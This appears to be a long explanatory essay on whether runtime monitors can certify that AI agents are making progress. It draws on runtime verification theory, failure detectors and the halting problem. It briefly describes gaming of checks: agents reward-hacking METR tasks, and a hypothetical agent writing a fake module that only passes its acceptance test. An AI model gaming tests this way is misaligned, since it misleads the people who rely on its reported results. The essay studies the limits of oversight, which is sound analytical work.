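# Can runtime monitors certify that an autonomous agent is making progress?

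## Agents, monitors and four meanings of progress

A runtime monitor is a program that watches another program as it runs and gives verdicts on its behaviour so far. Engineers use monitors when they cannot work out beforehand everything a system might do, which is clearly the case with AI agents. An agent is a system, these days usually a language model in a loop, that chooses actions, receives their results and carries on until something stops it. A monitor for an agent often looks for harm, such as a deleted database or a leaked password, but anyone paying for the run also wants to know whether the agent is getting closer to its goal. It is hard to tell whether an agent is closer after six hours of work than it was after one, and harder still to write a program that can establish this. Part of the difficulty is that "progress" can mean at least four different things.

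### The agent loop

Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, describes an agent as a model that runs tools repeatedly until a stop condition holds. In each round, the model reads the goal and the record of the run so far, then requests a tool call, such as opening a file, running a command or sending a message. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out the call and adds the result to the record, which the model reads before choosing the next step. Prakash (2026), in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, finds this loop in most agents, from Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code to personal assistants such as OpenClaw.

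This loop is not guaranteed to end when the goal is met. It typically ends when the model stops calling tools or the harness stops it. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide to one of the company's strongest models, warns that on long tasks the model sometimes ends a turn before the work is done. It may stop after listing the remaining work, or at an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout. An agent can also keep running without producing a result.

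For a long time this hardly mattered, because the loops were short and somebody was sitting there. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code worked for a median of around 45 seconds before it stopped for any reason. Even the 99.9th percentile, roughly the longest stretch in a thousand, only passed 45 minutes in January 2026, up from under 25 minutes about three months earlier. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that the new model had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (written it out so that a computer can check every step) in 30 hours. Ordinary users run long jobs too. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a set of customer stories, Alberti of the software company Cognition recalls telling an agent at bedtime not to stop until morning, and waking to find that it had worked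 for eight hours and was "actually making real progress". The word "actually" suggests that Alberti did not take eight hours of work as proof of progress.

(A caution about hours. The "time horizon" figures that often appear in the news do not say how long an agent works alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluation group's own page on them, explains that they measure the difficulty of a task by the time a human expert needs for it. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete.)

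When a person is at the keyboard, that person is the monitor. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 human interruptions by cause. Of these, 32% were to supply missing context or corrections, and 17% were because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Experienced users let the agent act without approving each step about twice as often as new users did, but they watched it and interrupted more, in around 9% of turns against 5%. On an overnight run, nobody is watching. Another story in Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes how one wrong assumption at the start used to waste five-hour runs at the Japanese company Rakuten, where only a person checking in would catch the mistake. It says the newer model checks its own work. That may well be true, but the claim comes from the company selling the model, and it leaves the agent's own report as the only evidence of progress.

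### What a monitor has to go on

A runtime monitor is a program that watches a run. The terms used here come from Bollig's (2026) lecture notes in *Runtime Verification*. A trace is the sequence of states or events that a run produces. For an agent, that might be every tool call with its result, perhaps with a snapshot of the files after each one. A prefix is the finite part of the trace seen so far, which is all the monitor has while the run continues. A verdict is the monitor's output for a given requirement. It is "satisfied" if the requirement holds however the run might continue, "violated" if the requirement fails however the run might continue, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

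One of Bollig's small examples shows how these fit together. A system emits the letter p any number of times, then exactly one of r or e, then p forever. The letter e stands for an error, and the requirement is that no error ever happens. As long as only p's arrive, the verdict is "inconclusive". If e arrives, it is "violated". If r arrives, it is "satisfied", because we know in advance that the system never emits both r and e. Without that description of the system, the verdict after the same r would have to remain "inconclusive" forever. Nobody has such a description of a language model, so any "satisfied" verdict about the future will need other support.

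The monitor may also observe only part of the system. Bollig gives a second system in which the error produces nothing the monitor can observe, so a faulty run and a healthy one look identical forever, and no monitor can tell them apart. Similarly, a monitor that reads an agent's commands but has no access to the database they act on can't distinguish runs that differ only in the database.

Suppose a company has a program made of twelve modules, or self-contained parts, written in an old programming language, and wants an agent to convert each module to a new language. Each converted module has to pass its own acceptance test, an automatic check the company wrote beforehand. The agent can read and write files and run the tests. This example is invented, but the type of work is real. Anthropic credits Fable 5.2 with helping its engineers through software migrations that would otherwise have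 been infeasible. The trace might begin: read module 1, write a converted version, run its test, fail, write it again, run the test, pass. Two hundred steps later, five tests pass. On that prefix, the verdict on whether all twelve will eventually pass is inconclusive.

### Stuck, stopped or advancing

People want monitors to do three different jobs but tend to talk about them as one. Macedo separates them fairly well, making a no-progress detector, a budget ceiling and a verification step distinct parts of a well-made loop.

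Detectors for stuck agents look for common symptoms, such as the same command run nine times or fifty steps without a new passing test. This is educated guessing, and it can produce both false alarms and missed failures. Prakash's main example is an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order, then waits three weeks for the goods. The agent is idle for most of that time, but nothing is wrong. A detector tuned on coding agents would raise a false alarm on the first afternoon. When a detector raises no alarm, we learn only that the symptoms on its list are absent. It will miss an agent that makes a new mistake every time.

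Forcing an agent to stop requires no understanding of the task. The harness counts steps, tokens or dollars and stops the agent at a limit. If the limit is actually enforced, this works for every agent and every task, but it guarantees only that the agent stops, not that it makes progress. Macedo insists that an exhausted budget must never count as success, and wants every loop to finish in a named state: success, no-op (there was nothing to do), blocked, stalled or exhausted. Macedo reviewed fifty publicly catalogued loops by hand and found that 74% name their end states, while the rest make it possible to mistake giving up for finishing.

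Certifying that an agent is making progress is the hard part. The certificate must show that the run is nearer its goal than it was before, using conditions that another party can check and that together imply this claim. A verification step is similar, but it usually tests whether the work is done. The main check in 70% of Macedo's fifty loops is deterministic or a fixed rule, so completion tests are fairly common in practice. But a test that returns "not done" at both hour one and hour three doesn't show whether the agent advanced in between. The twelve modules help because they replace one yes-or-no question with twelve, whose answers can change one at a time.

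### Four meanings of progress

In the weakest sense, progress means that the state after a step differs from the state before it. This is easy to observe and to satisfy. Suppose the agent on module 4 has two ways of handling dates, each of which breaks a different part of the test, and it keeps switching between them. The files change with every switch, but the run never ends unless something stops it.

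Progress can also mean that the run will eventually end. A cap of 500 steps guarantees this, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will finish converting any of the twelve modules. The agent may spend all 500 steps rewriting module 1, or stop at step 40 with a list of the modules it has yet to convert.

A stronger claim is that some measure of the remaining work falls. For the conversion task, the obvious measure is the number of modules that currently fail their acceptance tests, which starts at twelve and should reach zero. If this count fell at every step, the run could last at most twelve steps, because the count cannot go below zero. Computer scientists use the same idea, called a ranking function, to prove that programs halt. In practice, an agent may take dozens of steps between one fall and the next, and a repair to code that several modules share can raise the count again. Even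 a steady fall can mislead. If the agent writes a module 9 that only recognises the inputs in its test and returns the expected answers, the test passes and the count drops from four to three, even though the company still has no working module 9.

The company wanted progress in the strongest sense, which is getting closer to the goal in the world. Here the goal is a program in the new language that does what the old one did, and the acceptance tests are a proxy for it. How far a measure can diverge from its goal depends a lot on the task. In the Fermat case the gap is small, because a proof checker examines every step and, if the theorem is stated correctly, a proof it accepts is what was wanted. Ordinary software has no comparable check. METR picks tasks with clear success criteria that a program can score, but it still searches the runs for reward hacks, where an agent gets the score without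 doing the task as intended. Programs and people flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then examine them.

Gorman (2026), in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, goes further and argues that many people who boast of long unattended runs have not noticed that their code is broken. His evidence is mutation testing, which deliberately adds small faults to a program to see whether its tests catch them. He writes that in the runs he has looked into, it usually points to a high chance of undetected breakage. Mutation testing measures the tests rather than the code, so a bad result shows that the tests could miss faults, not that they have. But if the tests could miss faults, a falling count of failed tests does not prove the strongest kind of progress.

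The order of the four meanings reflects how much the person who wants the job done learns from each. The meanings don't form a strict logical chain, because a run can end without changing anything, and an agent can bring a goal closer for days without ever reaching it.

A real run shows that an agent can make progress in some of these senses without clearly making it in others. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an agent that the company put in charge of a small, live iPhone app for 24 hours, with $350 and the instruction to grow the business as much as possible. The agent made 1,129 tool calls. It made some legitimate changes to the code early on, then spent most of the day repeatedly searching for a distribution channel it could use. Much changed, and the time limit guaranteed that the run would end. The app went from 61 users to 66, but it took in no new revenue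 and the balance fell to $250.50. Whether the remaining work shrank depends on whether growth is measured in users or money, and the instruction does not settle which. This is one run of one agent, so it is little evidence of what agents in general can do. It does show a difficulty that is easy to miss with the twelve modules, which come with a measure. For a goal like "grow this business", somebody has to choose the measure before any monitor can track it.

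### Safety and liveness

Requirements on a run come in two basic kinds, and much of what a monitor can do with a requirement depends on its kind. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and every violation shows up in some finite prefix of the run. For example, "the agent never alters an acceptance test" is a safety property. If the agent alters a test at step 212, the first 212 steps prove the violation, and nothing later can undo it.

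A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and no finite prefix of a run can violate it. "At some point all twelve tests pass" is a liveness property. If module 12 still fails after ten thousand steps, the next attempt might work, so the monitor cannot report "violated". It can report "satisfied" when all twelve tests pass together, but by then the company no longer needs to ask. Some other requirements never allow a final verdict. Theorists call a requirement "monitorable" only if a final verdict always remains possible, whatever has happened so far.

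## What a monitor can conclude from a finite record

The exact definitions of safety and liveness determine which verdicts a monitor can give. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) model a run as an infinite sequence of states. If a run stops, its last state repeats forever. A property is the set of runs that meet a requirement.

### The two definitions and the theorem that joins them

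Write α for a finite prefix, β for an infinite continuation, and αβ for the whole run.

- P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite prefix α such that αβ is outside P for every β.
- P is a liveness property if for every finite prefix α there is some β such that αβ is in P.

Alpern and Schneider's definition of liveness requires only that a successful continuation exists, however unlikely. One of their examples is that a process "makes progress infinitely often", so progress has been a standard case of liveness for about forty years.

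The company with the twelve modules requires that the agent never alters an acceptance test, which is a safety property, and that at some point all twelve tests pass, which is a liveness property. The combined requirement is neither kind. It isn't a safety property, because an agent that does nothing forever violates it even though the agent could still have met it from any point in the run. It isn't a liveness property, because once the agent alters a test, nothing it does later can meet the requirement. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property combines a safety property and a liveness property, both of which a run must meet.

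To show that any property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, let S contain the runs whose every prefix has some continuation in P. S is a safety property because a run outside S has a prefix with no continuation in P, and therefore none in S. Let L contain the runs in P and all the runs outside S. A run in both S and L must be in P, and every run in P is in both, so P is exactly their intersection. L is a liveness property because every prefix has a continuation in L. If a prefix has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If it has none, all its continuations are outside S and therefore in L.

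Whatever definition of progress the company writes down, then, a monitor can correctly report "violated" only when the record violates S. The split matters because S is the smallest safety property containing P, so every violation of P that a finite record can show is also a violation of S. Splitting alone would mean little, because Alpern and Schneider also prove that any property is the intersection of two liveness properties, as long as the system has at least two states.

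In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) give the corresponding result for the verdict "satisfied". A property is a guarantee property if every run that meets it has a finite prefix that proves it. Every property contains a largest guarantee property, which they call its guarantee kernel, and a monitor can confirm the property on exactly the runs in that kernel. The kernel is the whole property for "at some point all twelve tests pass", but it is empty for "the agent keeps making improvements forever".

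### Always, eventually and inconclusive

Linear-time temporal logic (LTL) is a compact notation for such requirements. The formula □p ("always p") means that p holds now and in every later state, and ◇p ("eventually p") means that p holds now or in some later state. The formula □◇p means that ◇p holds in every state, so p holds infinitely often, while ◇□p means that p holds in every state from some point on.

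LTL describes infinite runs, but a monitor has only a finite prefix. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart therefore gave LTL a three-valued semantics, now known as LTL3, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*. Its values are true, false and inconclusive. Bollig uses the same three verdicts for a monitor that has no information about the system and so must consider every possible continuation.

Amjad and colleagues treat "inconclusive" as the absence of a truth value, rather than a value between true and false. Before a run begins, "eventually a" and "eventually not a" are both inconclusive. Yet "eventually a, or eventually not a" is already true, because a must either hold or not hold in the first state. Two inconclusive parts usually make an inconclusive whole, but here they make a true one, so a monitor can't work out its verdict on the whole from its verdicts on the parts.

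A monitor can rewrite the formula after each state, a method known as formula progression. If the formula is ◇done and the job is not yet done, the formula stays ◇done. Once the job is done, the formula becomes "true" and the monitor can stop. Amjad and colleagues proved that this method yields exactly the LTL3 verdicts, provided that the monitor recognises every formula that has become trivially true or trivially false. Checking for that in full can take a lot of computation, so practical tools often use simplifications that sometimes delay the verdict.

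### Four ways to ask for progress

Let "done" mean all twelve tests pass, and let an "improvement" be an action that makes a failing module pass. Suppose the company's engineers send the agent requests during the run. The company could then ask for progress in at least four ways.

| Specification | Formula | Can a monitor confirm it? | Can a monitor refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eventually done | ◇done | Yes | Never |
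| Every request is eventually answered | □(request → ◇answer) | Never | Never |
| Improvement recurs forever | □◇improvement | Never | Never |
| An improvement within every 40 actions | □(improvement within the next 40 actions) | Never | Yes |

"Eventually done" is the liveness property from before, which becomes true once all twelve tests pass together and which no prefix can make false.

A monitor can never reach a verdict on "every request is eventually answered", because any finite prefix of a run can be continued so that the run violates the property or so that it satisfies it. If the engineers send requests forever and the agent answers none, the run violates the property. If the agent answers everything outstanding and no new request arrives, the run satisfies it. Amjad and colleagues conclude that no runtime monitor will ever be useful for this property.

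The same argument covers "improvement recurs forever": after any prefix, improvements might keep coming or might never come again.

A monitor can report a violation of the requirement "an improvement within every 40 actions" as soon as 40 actions in a row bring no improvement. It can never confirm that the requirement holds, because 40 actions without improvement could follow any record that has met it so far.

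Both formulas about improvement poorly fit a job that ends. There are only twelve modules, so improvements can recur forever only if modules keep breaking. An agent that breaks and repairs module 3 forever would satisfy □◇improvement, while a finished job would break the 40-action rule. The sensible version adds "until the job is done", and a monitor can confirm that version when the job is complete.

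In *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020) point out that developers write handlers that can never run, such as an alarm for the violation of "eventually done". Their tool, Monic, determines whether a formula can still yield satisfaction, violation, both or neither. It can do the same for each state of a monitor, so that a program can discard a monitor once it can no longer reach a verdict.

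The word "never" in the table depends on counting every conceivable continuation of the record. Suppose the agent deletes the only copy of the old program. A person would say that the job can no longer succeed, but LTL3 still counts continuations in which the tests pass. *Monitorability of Expressive Verdicts* (Gorostiaga and Sánchez) discusses how assumptions about a system can rule some continuations out. If the company added the assumption that nobody can convert a module whose source is gone, the monitor could refute "eventually done" in this case, though the verdict could be wrong if the assumption were false. Analysing the agent's program instead of its record would run into the halting problem.

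### What "monitorable" promises

Pnueli and Zaks defined monitorability relative to a particular prefix. A property is monitorable after a prefix s if some finite continuation of s would settle whether the property is satisfied or violated. In *An Operational Guide to Monitorability*, Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019) argue that later authors often overlook the role of the prefix. Calling a property monitorable without naming a prefix requires specifying whether the condition must hold after every prefix or only after some prefix. Most of the literature uses "every" and credits it to Pnueli and Zaks, but Aceto and colleagues think the original intent was closer to "some".

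The two readings disagree about the requirement "either the agent finishes before its first crash, or it sends status reports forever", which is monitorable under "some" but not under "every". If the agent finishes without a crash, the requirement holds and the monitor can report so. If a crash comes first, the requirement holds only if the agent sends status reports forever, which the monitor cannot determine from any finite record.

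More broadly, they complain that the field has no agreed definition of monitorability and that few definitions specify what a monitor will deliver. An often-cited definition by Falcone and colleagues was supposed to match the safety and guarantee properties, but Aceto and colleagues show that it also admits "this happens infinitely often". They propose a scale of guarantees instead. The weakest is soundness, which means that the monitor never gives a wrong verdict. Every property has a sound monitor, because a monitor that never gives a verdict is sound. An informative monitor reaches a verdict on at least one run. A persistently informative monitor can still reach one after any prefix, which corresponds to the "every" reading. Higher on the scale are monitors that catch all violations, which exist exactly for safety properties, and monitors that catch all satisfactions, which exist exactly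 for guarantee properties.

The company's combined requirement, that the agent never alters a test and eventually passes all twelve, is monitorable even under the stricter reading, because after any prefix the agent might still alter a test, and the monitor could then report a violation. But if the agent leaves the tests alone and never converts a single module, the monitor will never reach a verdict. The requirement is monitorable only because of its safety half, the ban on altering tests, so calling it monitorable doesn't show that anyone is checking for progress.

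Amjad and colleagues arranged the competing definitions of monitorability into a hierarchy and checked all their proofs in Isabelle/HOL, a proof checker. The widest useful class, weak monitorability, contains the properties that at least one prefix can settle. A narrower class contains the properties for which a verdict remains possible after every prefix. It includes all safety properties, all guarantee properties and every finite combination of them using "and", "or" and "not". The narrowest class, strong monitorability, contains the properties that every run settles in finite time, which are exactly those that are both safety and guarantee properties.

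One counterexample shows that unending progress falls outside the hierarchy. A monitor can confirm that an agent has made at least one improvement, at least two, or any other finite number. Meeting all of these requirements at once takes infinitely many improvements, and no monitor can confirm or refute that, because a finite record cannot show whether progress will continue forever.

### Deadlines and what they cost

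A deadline removes the difficulty by changing the requirement. "Eventually done" is a liveness property, but "done within 500 actions" is both a safety property and a guarantee property. The monitor can report "satisfied" or "violated" by action 500. Gorostiaga and Sánchez note that logics that put a time limit on every "eventually" always yield a verdict after finitely many steps.

Short deadlines can together imply that a job will eventually finish. Suppose an agent must get twelve modules to pass. If at least one more module passes within every 40 actions until the job is done, and no module that passes ever fails again, the job takes at most 12 × 40 = 480 actions. A monitor can catch any breach of either condition, and together the conditions imply eventual completion, a liveness property that the monitor could not have refuted directly. Progress certificates use the same idea, but with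 subtler measures than a count of modules.

A deadline also stops runs that are slow but sound. Suppose module 7 depends on a date library that the agent has to rewrite first, and the rewrite takes 55 actions. A monitor with a limit of 40 actions reports a violation 15 actions before the improvement arrives. The agent did miss the deadline, but that doesn't show it would have failed. A longer limit would let this run continue, but it would also waste more time on runs that are stuck.

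No time limit is safe for all runs unless there is a bound on how long sound work can take. Bollig gives an example from fault detection with the same structure. In one system, every hidden error eventually produces a visible signal, but the delay can be any finite length, so no fixed waiting time is long enough to detect the error in every faulty run.

The 40-action rule also assumes that the agent will reach its fortieth action. If a tool call hangs at action 30, the count stops and the alarm never sounds. Amjad and colleagues assume that another state always follows, whereas Aceto and colleagues allow a run to stop at any point. If a run can stop at any point, a monitor can detect every satisfaction and every violation only for trivial properties, which either all runs meet or none do. A deadline for an agent therefore needs a clock that keeps running when the agent stops acting.

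### Slow and stuck look alike

Engineers of distributed systems, in which computers work together by exchanging messages, have dealt with silent machines for decades. In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, Chandra and Toueg consider systems with no limit on how long a message or a step may take. If a machine in such a system goes quiet, nobody can tell whether it has crashed or is only "very slow". This is essentially why the machines cannot reliably agree on a decision if even one of them may crash.

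Their remedy is to accept a detector that makes mistakes and to specify which mistakes it may make. Completeness means that the detector eventually and permanently suspects every process (running program) that has crashed. Accuracy limits false suspicions. Neither property is useful alone, because a detector can achieve completeness by permanently suspecting every process, or accuracy by never suspecting any.

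With adaptive timeouts, a detector can eventually suspect every crashed process and no healthy one. Each process regularly sends an "I am alive" message. If the message doesn't arrive in time, the detector suspects the process. If it arrives later, the detector stops suspecting the process and lengthens the timeout for that process. Chandra and Toueg prove that this works if, from some moment on, delays and processing speeds stay within fixed limits, even if the moment and the limits are unknown. A crashed process stops sending messages, so the detector eventually suspects it permanently. Each mistake about a healthy process lengthens the timeout, so after finitely many mistakes the timeout exceeds the true limit and the mistakes stop.

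However, nobody can tell from the theorem when the detector will become permanently accurate, because the limits and the time they begin to hold are unknown. If there are no such limits, the false suspicions can go on forever.

The result carries over to agents only in part. An "I am alive" message shows that a process is running, but an agent can keep running without making progress, for example by switching endlessly between two ways of handling dates. To detect a lack of progress, the monitor would have to wait for improvements, and the theorem would then require a limit on the time between improvements in a healthy run. If each module is much harder than the last, the timeout may be too short every time. A job with twelve modules also offers at most a few chances to correct the timeout, so the job could easily end before an "eventually accurate" monitor becomes accurate.

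The harm a false suspicion does depends on how the system treats the suspected process. In Chandra and Toueg's scheme, the process keeps running, so a false suspicion causes only delay. Isis, an older toolkit for distributed systems, forced suspected processes out of the system as if they had crashed. Its detector therefore never appeared to be wrong, but every premature timeout removed a healthy process. Isis had to set its timeouts near the worst case, at more than ten seconds, while a detector that can withdraw its suspicions can set them near the average.

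Like Isis, a harness that kills an agent on timeout acts on a suspicion that may be false. It also loses evidence that could be used to set a better timeout, because a killed agent can't show the late improvement that would have proved the suspicion wrong. If false alarms do serious harm, it makes more sense for the first timeout to alert a person or trigger a closer check, and for the harness to kill the agent only after a much longer one.

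### Numbers in place of verdicts

A monitor can also give provisional verdicts, judging the record as if the run ended now. For requirements about the endless future, these verdicts can be close to arbitrary. Amjad and colleagues describe a light that flashes on and off forever, and a requirement that it be on infinitely often. The provisional verdict changes each time the light switches on or off. Likewise, the verdict on "improvement recurs forever" would be positive just after an improvement and negative after the next action.

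A number is often more useful than a yes-or-no verdict. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, 2023) studies properties that assign a value to each run, such as the longest time between a request and its answer. The longest wait so far can only grow, so a single wait of 41 minutes permanently refutes the claim that the longest wait is at most 40 minutes. If that claim is false, some wait will eventually exceed 40 minutes. A deadline is a threshold on this number. A monitor that reports the number lets the reader choose the threshold, and the reader may know that module 7 is the hard one.

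The long-run average response time depends on infinitely many future waits, which can outweigh any finite past. Henzinger and colleagues show that no finite record can refute a claim that this average is at least, or at most, a given value. A monitor can accurately report "one improvement every 20 actions so far", but that places no limit on the long-run rate.

Some facts about a run can't be established however long a monitor waits. Gorostiaga and Sánchez consider a run that produces the values 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. A monitor can rule out each finite maximum in turn, but it can never report that there is no maximum, because the values might stop rising at any moment. The same problem arises with an agent whose gaps between improvements keep growing without bound. The gaps will eventually exceed any limit the company proposes, but no finite record can prove that they will exceed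 every limit.

Exact numbers also take memory, since a monitor with a fixed number of internal states cannot count arbitrarily high. *A Monitoring-Oriented Theory and Classification of Quantitative Specifications* (Saraç, 2025) shows that for some properties, extra states or registers give strictly better approximations. This hardly matters for one agent and twelve modules, because a few counters take little memory, but choosing what to count is harder.

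### Enforcement

Some monitors can intervene as well as report. Fred Schneider, who co-wrote *Defining Liveness*, later studied monitors that stop a program just before a forbidden step, and showed that they can enforce only safety properties. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (a different Bauer from the one behind LTL3) also allowed the monitor to suppress and insert actions. Such a monitor can enforce some properties beyond safety by holding back a series of actions until the whole series is acceptable and then releasing it. Falcone and colleagues placed the enforceable properties within the wider classification of temporal properties, and found that they include requirements of the form "this happens infinitely often", on which a monitor that only observes can never give a verdict.

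Enforcement does not guarantee progress, because the theory counts a finite, acceptable output as a success. Suppose the harness keeps the agent's edits in a separate copy and merges them into the company's main copy only when another module passes its tests and none has broken. The main copy then never gets worse, as measured by the tests. But if the agent gets stuck on the twelfth module, the monitor cannot write it, so the main copy stays at eleven modules even though the monitor has enforced its rule correctly.

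## Why no general test for progress exists

A monitor that sees only the trace lacks information that no amount of computing power can replace. The monitor could also be given everything that determines what the agent will do: the model's weights, the harness, the tools, every file the agent can reach, and the random numbers the model will use to choose its words. Even with all this information, no program can always determine correctly whether an arbitrary agent will make progress again.

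Reading the agent's code does help in easy cases. If an agent has entered a loop that does nothing and has no exit, a monitor that reads the code can report this at once, while a monitor limited to the trace might never detect it. The impossibility result rules out only a test that works for every agent.

### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, eventually stops. No algorithm can do this correctly for all programs and inputs, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's work in the 1930s.

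Suppose a program H could always correctly determine whether a given program halts on a given input. We could then write a program G that takes any program's code and uses H to check whether that program halts when its input is its own code. If H returns "halts", G loops forever, and if H returns "runs forever", G stops. When G runs on its own code, it therefore does the opposite of whatever H returned. This contradicts the assumption that H is always correct, so H cannot exist.

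G is an odd program, but ordinary ones can be hard to judge too. A few lines of code can search all positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n above 2, and stop if aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. The program never stops, because Fermat's Last Theorem states that no such numbers exist, but mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove the theorem.

### From halting to progress

The same impossibility carries over to agents by a reduction, which turns one problem into another. For any program P and input x, we can build an agent for the company's conversion job. Five modules already pass their tests, and the agent has a correct version of module 6 stored. Its next action is to run P on x, with no time limit. If P halts, the agent puts module 6 in place and finishes. If P never halts, the agent waits forever. So the agent makes another useful edit exactly when P halts on x.

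Suppose a monitor could always correctly determine whether an agent will make progress again. To find out whether a program P halts on input x, anyone could mechanically build an agent that makes progress again exactly when P halts on x, then give the agent's code to the monitor. The monitor would answer "yes" if P halts and "no" otherwise. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such monitor can exist.

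*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) uses the same construction for safety. Its agent runs a tool and, if the tool returns, runs a dangerous program. The difficulty comes from the tool, since the language model always finishes its reply. The paper also proves that for any predictor that always answers, there is an agent it gets wrong on every input. In the version for progress, the agent runs the predictor on the agent's own code, makes a useful edit if the prediction is "no more progress", and otherwise does nothing.

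Nobody builds agents like these, but agents constantly run code whose behaviour nobody has checked. When the company's agent tests its new module 6, the test runs code that the agent has just written, and if that code contains an endless loop, the test never returns. The theorem shows that no single method can judge all agents, though it doesn't show that any particular agent is hard to judge.

### What Rice's theorem covers

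In the early 1950s, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to a very wide class of questions. Rice's theorem concerns properties that depend only on which inputs a program gives an output for and what those outputs are. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

For example, suppose a test could always determine whether a program is a correct conversion of module 6. Given a program P and an input x, we can write a new program that first runs P on x, ignores the result, and then behaves like a known correct conversion. If P halts on x, the new program is a correct conversion. If P runs forever, the new program never produces output, so it isn't one. The test would therefore decide whether P halts on x.

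No general test can establish progress in the strongest sense, where a converted module must do what the old one did on every input. An acceptance test avoids this problem by checking only a finite number of inputs, which is also why the fake module 9 could pass.

Other questions about progress fall outside the theorem, though some of them are undecidable anyway.

| Question | Does Rice's theorem cover it? | Does a general algorithm exist? |
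|---|---|---|
| Does this program convert module 6 correctly for every input? | Yes | No |
| Will this agent make another useful edit? | Only if its edits count as its output | No |
| Will this agent ever reach a certain internal state? | No | No |
| Will this agent stop within 500 steps? | No | Yes: run it for 500 steps |
| Does the log so far contain a passed test? | No | Yes: read the log |

Whether a program reaches a given internal state is undecidable. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) gives this as an example of Rice's theorem. Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply, because two programs can compute the same outputs while passing through different states, so the proof needs its own reduction from the halting problem.

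### Waiting confirms only one answer

Running a program until it stops confirms that it halts, but no amount of waiting can show that it never will. Progress has the same asymmetry. If another useful edit is coming, a monitor that keeps watching will eventually see it. If none is coming, the monitor can sometimes prove this from the code, but no method finds a proof in every case. "Eventually done" had the same asymmetry for a monitor without the code, because the record could always continue in more than one way. Here the code allows only one continuation, but there is still no general way to find out whether it contains another useful edit.

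There is also no formula for how long to wait for a program to halt. If an algorithm could compute, from a program's length, the longest time that any halting program of that length can run, then running a program for that long would show whether it ever halts. No algorithm can determine this for every program. As programs get longer, the longest running time eventually exceeds any limit that an algorithm could compute.

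Deciding whether an agent halts on every input is harder than deciding whether it halts on one. A firm selling a conversion agent, for example, might want to know whether it finishes on every program a customer supplies. This requires that for every input there is some number of steps after which the agent halts. Logicians rank questions in the arithmetical hierarchy by how "for every" and "there is" alternate in them. Halting on one input is on level one because it takes a single "there is", and halting on every input is on level two because it takes a "for every" followed by a "there is". Waiting can't confirm either answer to the level-two question, because a "yes" would take infinitely many test runs and a "no" would require showing that the agent runs forever on some input. Even a device that solved the halting problem could not decide this question for all programs.

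Whether an agent will make progress forever is also a level-two question. Suppose an agent has an unlimited supply of small repairs to make. It runs P on input 0 and makes one repair when P halts, then does the same with inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. It keeps making repairs forever exactly when P halts on every input.

### Finite memory and step budgets

Halting is decidable in principle for real computers because their memory is finite. A machine with finite memory has finitely many possible states, so it must either halt or return to an earlier state. If it has no randomness or outside input, returning to an earlier state means it will repeat itself forever. A monitor could simulate such a machine until it halts or repeats a state.

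In practice the wait could be far too long. Melo and colleagues point out that one megabit of memory, less than a typical photograph takes up, allows 2^1,000,000 states, a number with about 300,000 digits. An agent's context window, the text that its model can read at one time, has 10^1,000,000 possible contents if it holds 200,000 tokens (pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000.

Franco and Gershenson prove that safety becomes decidable for agents with limited context, limited values and time limits on their tools. They also prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast method for solving it.

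Their result also requires a way to recognise the event. "Module 6 passes its test within ten minutes" meets this condition. "Module 6 now does what the old one did on every input" does not, because Rice's theorem rules out a general method for checking it. Limiting the agent's memory doesn't change that. The modules would have to be limited too, and checking them would then require another enormous search. Internet access is a further problem, because an agent can return to an earlier state and still do something new, since a website may reply differently the second time.

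A step budget or a deadline replaces the general question with an easy one. For example, the company can find out whether an agent will make a useful edit within 500 steps by running it for 500 steps, with a time limit on each. But a monitor that simulates the agent to get the answer does about as much work as the agent, so the company learns little that it wouldn't have learned by waiting.

### Programs that always halt

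In a total language, every program halts. Such a language may require the number of rounds in each loop to be fixed before the loop starts, or allow a function to call itself only on smaller parts of its input. Rocq, a system for computer-checked proofs, has restrictions of this kind.

A total language, in which every program halts, always leaves out some programs that do halt. Its programs that turn one number into another can be listed and numbered. A function that takes a number n, runs program n on the input n, and adds 1 to the result always halts, but it differs from every program on the list because it gives a different answer from program n on the input n. The language therefore can't express this function. For the same reason, it can't express its own interpreter, a program that can run any program in the language.

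A harness that always halts is easy to write. It can run a loop of at most 500 rounds with a time limit on every tool call. Without the time limits, an agent could run arbitrary Python code for as long as it likes, and the halting problem would apply to its tool calls. Franco and Gershenson similarly point out that if a list of approved tools includes an interpreter, the agent can pass any other program to it as data.

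Melo and colleagues want AI systems to halt by design. They note that an ordinary neural network always finishes, because it performs a fixed number of operations on each input, but an agent that runs the network in a loop may never finish. Their remedies include a global step counter and an internal parameter that forces the model into a final state after finitely many rounds. They also suggest giving the system a utility function U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t), where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a penalty that rises with time until it exceeds any possible reward. The counter halts the system whatever the model does, but the utility function works only if the system actually maximises it, which would have to be proved separately for a trained model.

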